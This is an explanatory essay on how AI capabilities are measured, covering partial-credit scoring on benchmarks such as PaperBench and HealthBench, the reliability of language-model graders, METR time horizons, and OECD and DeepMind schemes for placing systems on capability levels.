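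A list can also leave out the true cause of a failure. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, fell by 47% after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training had stopped it from learning when to end a text. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4. In an analysis that listed only reasoning skills, the drop would have looked like a severe loss of reasoning.

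BenchMIRT does not start from a list of capabilities, but Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. It chose reasoning and safety tests, and unsurprisingly, reasoning and safety emerged as the dimensions. People also had to interpret and name them. The *ADELE technical blog* defends choosing a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance, arguing that all cognitive tasks draw on common foundations. Keeping the same list also makes it easier to compare results over time, though it doesn't show that the list is right.

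Experiments can test part of a list of skills or difficulties. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided ten image and video tasks into 46 smaller steps, then gave 12 models the correct answers to the earlier steps. On the tasks meant to test thinking, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72%, which eliminated about half of the errors. Many apparent reasoning failures had therefore begun earlier, for example when a model misjudged where a camera was pointing. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three-quarters of the errors remained, which suggests that the models were weak at those tasks themselves.

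However, giving wrong answers to the earlier steps also improved the results of 10 of the 12 models on the thinking tasks, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing how to divide up the problem rather than from the answers. Hu and colleagues also found that the single most helpful answer provided 84% of the gain from providing all the answers, and that it was rarely the answer to the step a model was worst at. A profile that shows only a system's weakest skill may therefore lead developers to work on the wrong skill.

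### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

ADeLe's method and METR's horizons both define difficulty relative to people, but what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. Prunty and colleagues define their levels by how many people could meet a demand. They also discuss whether it is circular to use a language model to rate items for testing language models. They reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that other studies have found good agreement between such raters and experts. This reply addresses the accuracy of the ratings, but even an accurate rating of human difficulty could be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine.

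The evidence for time horizons is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of the original study, reports that the time experts take on a task strongly predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes, though the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

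An evaluator could estimate each item's difficulty entirely from AI results, as ordinary item response theory does, instead of relying on its difficulty for humans. But the scale would be harder to interpret. A manager who understands "a two-hour task" would not know what "a difficulty of 1.3" means, and the numbers may change when the group of systems changes. Fithian keeps human time as the unit but estimates from the data how it converts into difficulty for AI, and recommends publishing plots of that conversion beside the time horizons.

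The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the group of people METR timed was very small and biased, and that the tasks were unrealistic. Those problems affect individual horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR had, their times would understate how much harder those tasks were, and the trend could be wrong.

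## Credit for incomplete work

METR scores each run as a success or a failure when calculating time horizons, so an agent that does 90% of a ten-hour task can get the same score as one that does nothing. Other evaluators give credit for partial completion, which is how much of a single task a system finishes. System D, for example, does 60% of every task and completes none. Partial mastery, by contrast, concerns which tasks a system can do.

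### How evaluators award partial credit

The simplest design divides a long task into milestones and records how many the agent reaches. If the milestones are finding a bug, writing a fix and passing the tests, an agent whose fix fails the tests earns two-thirds of the credit. Milestones suit tasks whose steps have a fixed order, because an agent usually can't reach a later milestone without reaching the earlier ones.

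When a task has many requirements and no fixed order, evaluators can use a rubric, which lists the requirements and gives each a weight. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to split the replications into 8,316 requirements, which they arranged in trees. A grader marks each requirement at the end of a branch as met or not met, and the score at each fork is the weighted average of the scores below it.

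Suppose a paper has two findings with weights of 3 and 1. For the first finding, writing the code and running it each have a weight of 1, and matching the published result has a weight of 2. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets a different result earns 50% for that finding. If it also fully replicates the second finding, its total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5%.

In the original study's main experiment, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% with different agent software, which kept it working until its time ran out. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported much higher scores on Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the grader reads the code and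 nobody runs it: 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. It is fairer to compare these scores with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, although the graders and agent software differed.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses weighted rubrics to grade medical advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries. Its criteria describe what an answer should include or avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. A typical summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

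On HealthBench, an answer gains points for good content and loses them for bad content. Its score is the total divided by the most it could have earned. For example, a rubric might award 5, 3 and 2 points for three pieces of good advice and deduct 3 points for a dangerous dose. An answer with the first two pieces of advice and the dangerous dose would score (5 + 3 − 3)/10, or 50%. A harmless answer with only the first piece of advice would also score 50%. In Qwen's comparison, Qwen3.8-Max scored 60.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 52.4%.

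Mathematical proofs need a different approach because a gap in one step can invalidate everything after it. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts mark each proof from 0 to 7 using a scheme that allots points to particular steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) adopts this scale for 145 competition problems because a verdict of correct or incorrect hides differences in quality. *QEDBENCH* (2026) uses unevenly spaced grades for university-level proofs, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a flaw in the explanation. Its 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking.

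AI systems now do very well on such problems. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), while the best model available before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that year's contest. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the 2026 IMO (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30 out of 42. The gold-medal cutoff was 29.

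*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) marked other systems' proofs from the same contest more strictly, giving 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step was unproved. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems by that standard. The Nemotron system would have lost the one point it received on each of two problems and finished with 28, one point short of gold, although the cutoff might have fallen if the organizers had marked everyone this way.

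### When the scoring rule changes the winner

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agents G and H each attempt 100 tasks. G finishes 40 and completes 10% of the steps in each of the others. H finishes 20 and completes 80% of the steps in each of the others. G scores higher, 40 to 20, if only finished tasks count, but H scores higher, 84 to 46, if each task earns credit for the fraction of its steps completed.

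| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 40 | 20 |
| Score with credit for steps | 46 | 84 |

Which agent is more useful depends on what happens to the unfinished work. Suppose each task takes a person 10 hours, spread evenly over its steps. If the person can continue from where the agent stopped, G leaves 540 hours of work and H leaves 160. If the person has to start again, G leaves 600 hours and H leaves 800. H saves more time than G if the person can use more than about 35% of the steps the agent completed in the unfinished tasks.

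The amount of work left also depends on where the hard steps fall. If the last fifth of the steps takes 8 of the 10 hours, H leaves 640 hours of work even when the person can use everything it did, compared with 585 for G.

In published results, partial credit more often changes the size of a gap than reverses it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers to 615 business-school questions with and without partial credit.

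| Model | Average share of criteria met | Answers meeting every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is 6.8 points with partial credit and 17.6 points without it. Partial credit can also separate models that have the same pass rate. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in Qwen's table, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max both passed 27.0% of tasks, but their partial-credit scores were 45.1 and 52.4.

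### Does scoring create sudden improvement?

The main argument for partial credit is that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. If PaperBench had counted only complete replications, every agent in the original study would probably have scored zero, and the scores would not have distinguished the agent that scored 21.0% from the one that scored 2.6%.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make progress look abrupt. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often produced the jump.

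The table shows how this can happen. Each row represents a model attempting a ten-step task in which every step has the same independent chance of success.

| Chance of success at each step | Steps right if it attempts all ten | Steps done before the first mistake | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

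Between the second and third rows, the success rate at each step rises by 20 percentage points, while the success rate for the whole task rises from almost zero to more than a third. The milestone score, in the third column, is between these two rates when a mistake stops the agent from continuing.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They then produced apparent jumps in the performance of image-processing networks by choosing similarly harsh rules.

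Jason Wei responded that people want exact answers from arithmetic, and a sum with most of its digits right is still wrong. This is a good reason to report exact accuracy, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the model had been improving all along. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since users want to know when a model becomes useful and forecasters want to know whether that could have been predicted.

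Later work suggests that scoring explains some jumps but not all. Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from a model's size because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options, as well as to the right one.

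AI scores on the USAMO rose from under 5% to 98.2% in about a year, under marking that gives partial credit. This is weak evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues because their argument concerned model size, while developers also changed how they trained models during that year and the problems were different. The 0-to-7 scale can also be close to all-or-nothing in practice, since an incomplete proof may earn only one point.

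Partial credit can also make progress look smoother than it is. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they could have graded PaperBench only on whether results matched the original paper, but they added requirements for writing and running code so that scores would improve incrementally. A gradual rise in PaperBench scores therefore partly reflects the rubric's design.

### When unfinished work deserves credit

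The case against partial credit is strongest when the parts have no value on their own. Half of a working program may be useless to someone who can't program, though a programmer might finish it in an hour. The same submission can therefore deserve different scores for different users, and a rubric can't determine the score without specifying who will receive the work.

Early steps are often easier, and PaperBench weights requirements by their importance to the paper rather than their difficulty. When Starace and colleagues tracked o1's score over 36 hours, o1 initially outscored the human researchers, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The researchers started slowly and overtook it after about 24 hours. An evaluator who stopped the comparison after a few hours would have concluded that o1 was better at replicating research.

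Rubrics can also reward code that looks correct but doesn't run. On PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades code without running it, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test with the same agent software. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the code grade explained only about a quarter of the variation in the full score. The full version reduces this problem by running the code on a fresh machine. The grader can then compare the results with the paper and is more likely to spot any that the agent typed in instead of computing.

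Adding up points is especially risky when one mistake can cancel the value of everything else, as when a patient follows one dangerous recommendation in otherwise good advice. In *NPCBench* (2026), which tests advice on a cancer of the nose and throat, GPT-5.1 had the highest rubric score, 58.4, but the model that graded its answers found major errors in 14.6% of them. *NPCBench* therefore recommends reading rubric scores alongside error rates.

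A weakness of all-or-nothing scoring is that the result depends heavily on how many criteria the rubric lists. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion has a 59% chance of meeting all of them if there are five, but only 12% if there are 20. Patel and colleagues consider partial credit the more faithful measure for many open-ended questions, because a good answer need not mention everything in the instructor's solution. Requiring a model to meet every criterion gives a conservative lower bound.

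Some rubrics compromise between these approaches. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, scores each answer on whether it covers enough of them. This exposes gaps that the average hides, but the evaluator has to justify the threshold. A marking scheme can also make later points depend on earlier ones. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) marked proofs this way in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, so a proof with a gap in a fundamental step usually lost points elsewhere too.

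Partial credit is most informative when each step is useful by itself or someone can continue from where the agent stopped, and when each step's weight reflects the work it saves. All-or-nothing scoring is better for a task such as a bank transfer, where stopping halfway can leave the user worse off than before.

### When a language model does the grading

Detailed rubrics take a long time to apply. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini instead, which cost about $66 per attempt. They compared its grades with human grades for attempts at five papers, and it achieved an F1 of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.49. F1 combines the share of o3-mini's passes that matched the human grades with the share of human passes that o3-mini also gave.

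Random errors in grading individual requirements distort the overall score, even on a long rubric. Suppose a grader is wrong 17% of the time, whether or not a requirement is met. A submission that meets 20% of the requirements will score about 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or 30%, and one that meets 90% will score about 76%. The errors raise weak scores, lower strong ones and shrink a gap of 70 points to 46. Even perfect submissions would average only 83% with this grader. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the 2026 results, which reach 93.0%, so it must be either more accurate than this or more lenient.

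Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments and found a split in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the standard grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, even though physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. The HealthBench paper concluded that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found a small gap between model graders and physicians on 52 cases, with models at 0.667 to 0.674 and physicians at 0.728.

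Agreement at that level leaves a lot of uncertainty about the score for any single answer. When two physicians graded the same answers to 78 Japanese cases for *JHealthBench-L*, their scores differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. Averaging over thousands of conversations reduces the uncertainty, but it won't correct for a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Clearer questions with more context may help a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, though most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

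Olympiad proofs are difficult to grade for another reason. A false proof can look convincing, and an accurate mark depends on how much the mistake matters. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to USAMO problems and compared models' marks with those of experts. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement:

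kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. Under ordinary grading methods, every model was below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Many models marked too high. On average, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many out of 7 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Having Gemini 3 Pro argue for each possible mark and then judge the arguments raised its kappa from about 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overmarking to 0.3 points.

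*Beyond Benchmarks* reports better results for GPT-5.4 on the 2026 USAMO. The table shows the scores that three model graders and human reviewers gave to the same proofs.

| Who wrote the proofs | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

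Claude and Gemini both overrated the weaker proofs. Favoring their own work can't fully explain this, since Gemini graded Claude's proofs even more generously than Claude did. All three graders agreed about the strongest proofs, so checking a grader only on good work would have missed the problem. The human reviewers started from the models' marks, which may have made them agree more closely with GPT-5.4 than if they had marked independently.

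Model graders are more dependable when they only have to decide whether a proof passes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with human graders on 1,000 proofs. The models agreed with the humans on 80% to 87% of proofs, although failing every proof would have matched the humans on 66%. The humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. Requiring only a majority of the models to pass a proof raised that share to about one in four, but it also raised the share of good proofs passed from 78% to 91%.

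Using several graders does not correct mistakes they all make. At the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated its score at about 32, two points too high. Both gave too much credit to proofs on Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share. Such errors may also become more frequent when a system searches for the proof its graders score highest, because it will keep proofs whose flaws the graders miss.

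Graders can also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. In a small test of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that reversing the order of two English answers changed the model's verdict for 37% of pairs. In Hindi, the model preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences 25% of the time. An agent's record may contain many redundant steps, so evaluators who grade long tasks should check for a preference for padding.

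Strictness also varies with the model and the subject. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 graded more harshly than either of two groups of medical experts. One audit of a grader may not be enough. The grader in *NPCBench* agreed with physicians on 81.4% of judgments in one audit and 70.5% in another. In mathematics, researchers can avoid these errors by having models write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But the computer certifies only complete proofs, so the check doesn't establish how much credit an unfinished one deserves.

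## Placing a system on a scale of levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, grades AI in levels, each described in words by what a system can do. To explain why, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) gives the example of a government that learns that a model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro but still doesn't know whether the model could manage a classroom or negotiate a contract.

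Describing levels in words has other advantages. Experts can describe stages of progress in an ability such as social interaction, even though few tests for it exist. A description based on human abilities also stays useful after AI systems reach the top score on a benchmark and researchers move on to a harder one.

The drawback is that a system may meet most of a level's description but not all of it, or meet all of it only some of the time. Suppose a level has ten requirements. System A always meets the same six and never meets the other four, while system B has a 60% chance of meeting each requirement on each run. Which of them reaches the level depends on the rule for assigning levels.

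| Rule for awarding the level | System like A | System like B |
|---|---|---|
| Meets most of the requirements every time | Yes | No |
| Meets all of the requirements every time | No | No |
| Has met each requirement at least once in five runs | No | Yes, with 90% probability |

### The OECD's two rules

The OECD AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, cover nine abilities: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; handling objects; and robotic intelligence. Each ability has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

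A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The core group used formal tests where these existed, competitions, and analyses of individual systems, and relied on expert judgment for the rest. The ratings describe the best AI systems of November 2024. Four abilities received a 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other five received a 2. The OECD attributes this narrow spread to the design of the scales, which place past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top.

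*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) contains two rules for awarding a level. In the overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the level consistently and reliably. In the chapter on methods, the OECD says a rating means AI can reproduce "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, robustly and reliably. A system like A would receive the level only under the first rule.

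The two rules may partly concern different things. The OECD adds that any specific system may lack some aspects of a level, because a rating describes the state of the art as a whole. Several systems could then jointly meet a level that none of them meets alone. The creativity rating, for example, depends on systems such as AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while language models typically reach only level 2. But this explanation doesn't work for language, because the rating of 3 is based on large language models, and the OECD says that those models lack some aspects of level 3.

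### How the experts decided

The experts' decisions on four of the abilities show how differently they treated incomplete competence.

| Ability | What the experts found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language models had most aspects of level 3, but reasoned poorly and made up facts | 3 |
| Problem solving | Language models could handle problems in everyday wording, a level 3 ability, but were brittle | 2 |
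| Metacognition and critical thinking | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally performed at levels 2 to 3 | 2 |
| Vision | A few systems had limited level 4 abilities, but not reliably | 3 |

The OECD lists three failings of language models on the language scale: they could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning, they hallucinated (made up false information), and they could not learn dynamically. The last should not count against level 3, because the OECD's full descriptions require a level 3 system only to improve through further training by its developers, and reserve dynamic, lifelong learning for level 5.

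The other two failings are harder to excuse, because level 3 requires a system to interpret and generate correct meanings "reliably" and to show some logic. The full description of the level mentions "some forms" of logic, while the short version in the summary table mentions "advanced" logical reasoning. A minister who read only the summary would think language models more capable than the experts did.

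The experts were stricter about problem solving. They put language models at level 3 for the wording they could handle but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD gives these models a 1 overall, based on their weakest dimension. AI's overall rating of 2 for problem solving comes from older, symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules and outperform people in narrow areas such as planning deliveries.

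Hallucination therefore kept language models below level 3 in problem solving but not in language. This difference may be defensible, because one invented fact can ruin a long chain of reasoning, while an occasional mistake may be acceptable in typical level 3 language tasks, such as scoring essays and classifying texts. But if some failings matter more than others, counting "most aspects" is the wrong rule, and the level descriptions would have to identify which aspects are essential.

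The vision rating has the clearest evidence. The experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favoring those that did their chosen task fairly robustly. Half performed at level 2, many of the others at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts also assessed 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analyzing motion, and found a similar pattern. They concluded that level 3 was the highest level at which any system was robust.

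The experts withheld level 4 because none of the systems with level 4 abilities was dependable. This standard is close to the "all aspects" rule and much stricter than the decision on language. The small share of applications, three out of 120, is not by itself a reason to withhold level 4. If a rating describes the state of the art, one dependable level 4 system should be enough.

### Ratings from November 2024

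The OECD planned to rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 in its first update, due in early 2026, but no revised ratings appear to have followed. In the European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February 2026, the OECD team still called the indicators a beta version and said updating them was a priority for the year. By mid-2026, the project's web page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no new ratings.

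The OECD (2026) published that exposure measure in May. It compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels each occupation requires, and a small gap means high exposure. Any outdated AI ratings would make some occupations look less exposed than they are.

New models would not necessarily rise on every scale, however. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but this might not raise its level on the OECD's problem-solving scale, whose lower levels depend heavily on how a problem is presented. Level 2 covers problems stated in a field's conventional terms, and level 3 covers problems described in everyday language. Most olympiad problems are stated in conventional terms, so a literal reading of the scale would count solving them as evidence of level 2, however difficult they were.

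### Levels based on comparisons with people

Percentiles can define levels without long descriptions. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The framework grades how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the thresholds for three of the performance levels: a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

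People apply these thresholds differently, even though they look exact. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* lists AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a virtuoso, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes it as superhuman. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, which could support either label, depending on whether "outperforms everyone" means winning every game.

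A percentile also depends on the comparison group. Most adults can't read Japanese, so a poor translation program could outperform 90% of all adults and still be worse than almost every professional translator. The framework avoids this by comparing systems with skilled adults, but an evaluator then has to decide who counts as skilled.

Where skilled people perform similarly, small changes in a system's score can move it between levels. Suppose skilled adults average 80% on a test, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A system then needs 80% to count as competent, 86.4% to count as expert and 91.6% to count as a virtuoso. Coding agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points depending on which run an evaluator picked. With that much variation, the same system could count as expert in one run and barely more than competent in another.

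The framework's other dimension, generality, has the same difficulty as the OECD's first rule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes AGI to mean a system at the median human level on "most" cognitive tasks, which corresponds to DeepMind's "competent AGI". A system could meet that standard and still have serious weaknesses in a large minority of tasks.

#### Profiles instead of a single level

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), that replaces the single level with a profile of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions and reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each faculty. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent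 of a high-school education, instead of the skilled adults used before.

Burnell and colleagues, who discuss only hypothetical systems, expect a system that falls below the human median in even one faculty to struggle with some real tasks. They suggest that a system should reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties to match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate. The OECD similarly objects that outperforming 100% of people is hard to measure in practice.

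Most people would fail a requirement to reach the median in every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is higher because human abilities tend to be correlated. A system that met the requirement would be more evenly capable than a typical person, but a system that fell short in one faculty might still be more capable overall than most of the sample.

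A profile shows partial mastery well, since it scores memory separately from reasoning, so strength in one doesn't mask weakness in the other. It shows inconsistency less well, because systems like A and B get the same percentile when it is based on average scores. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty for each faculty and note that results on complex tasks can differ wildly between runs. They also acknowledge that several faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition, lack good tests.

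#### Scales for the whole world's population

Two systems at level 3 on different scales may not be equally impressive. The OECD acknowledges that its own scales vary in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give levels a common meaning by tying them to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

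level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would answer an item correctly, and success becomes B times rarer with each level. If B is 10, 10% of people can solve an item at level 1, 1% at level 2, and 0.1% at level 3.

Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the whole world would do on these items, since nobody has tested a random sample of humanity on them. They collected published results from five sources, including PISA and UK Biobank, a large British health study. They gave the models each item, the success rate of the people who had taken it and a description of those people.

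To check this method, the researchers had models predict a full sample's success rate on a test from the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. On ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. Using the subgroup's unadjusted rate as the prediction gave an average error of about 7 points.

The method did worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates. The unadjusted subgroup rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse. The check also required much less extrapolation than estimating results for everyone in the world, since each subgroup was part of the sample that the model had to predict.

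Romero and colleagues then calculated B separately for the ADeLe scales, on which a language model rates the demands of each item. The assumed base in the ADeLe rubrics was about 10 throughout, but the estimates of B varied widely.

| Scale | Estimated base | How much rarer success is at level 3 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 times |
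| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 26 times |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | about the same |

On the comprehension scale, higher-level items were hardly more difficult for people. On the scale for understanding other minds, they even appeared slightly easier, though the researchers had few difficult items to work with. The exact bases are uncertain because they depend on the language models' estimates, but they suggest that the same level number can represent very different achievements on different scales, even when the same team wrote all the descriptions.

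Calibrating a scale this way establishes how difficult the items are, but not where a system belongs on the scale. If a system solves 60% of the items that one person in 100 can solve, someone still has to decide whether 60% is enough to place the system at that level.

### Cut scores in education

School examiners have long had to make this kind of decision, and they have developed formal procedures for choosing a cut score, the lowest score that earns a grade or level.

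In the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of experts imagines a test-taker who only just deserves to pass. For each item, each panelist estimates the chance that this borderline person would answer correctly. The sum of these estimates is the panelist's cut score. For example, if a panelist's estimates for five items are 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 20%, the cut score is three right answers. Panelists usually discuss and revise their estimates, and the panel's cut score is the average of its members' cut scores.

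The bookmark method, which dates from the 1990s, starts from test results instead of guesses about each item. Test makers use item response theory to estimate the items' difficulty and print them in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each panelist places a bookmark where a borderline test-taker's chance of success would fall below a set level, usually two in three. The cut score is the ability that gives a two-in-three chance of success on the item at that point in the booklet.

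Both methods still depend on judgment, but they make it visible, so other people can see how far the panelists disagreed and recalculate the cut score without an outlier. The OECD's descriptions and expert discussions are harder to check, because nobody can tell from them how much hallucination would have put language models below level 3 in language.

Both methods are harder to use for AI. Teachers can imagine a borderline student because they have taught many, but few people have similar experience with borderline AI systems. The bookmark method also assumes that anyone who can solve the items just before the bookmark can solve nearly all the easier ones. AI systems often break that pattern, particularly when the items are ordered by how difficult people find them.

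Reaching a cut score set for humans can also be weaker evidence of competence in a machine than in a person. The potemkin study found that models could define concepts they could not use.

### How much success counts as mastery

The two-in-three chance in the bookmark method is a convention, and testing programs have chosen other figures. PISA uses about 62%. The US adult literacy survey of 1992 required an 80% chance of success, and its successor in 2003 required 67%. METR's time horizons depend on the same kind of choice, and are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

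The choice can change a system's level even though the system stays the same. Suppose a scale has five levels whose items have difficulties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a system has an ability of 3.5. With a discrimination of 1, the logistic curve of item response theory gives it a 92% chance of success on level 1 items, 82% on level 2, 62% on level 3, 38% on level 4 and 18% on level 5. A second system has the same ability but a discrimination of 3, so its success falls more steeply with difficulty. Its chance of success is 99.9% on level 1 items, 99% on level 2, 82% on level 3, 18% on level 4 and 1% on level 5.

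| Success required for mastery | First system's level | Second system's level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 2 |
| 95% | Below 1 | 2 |

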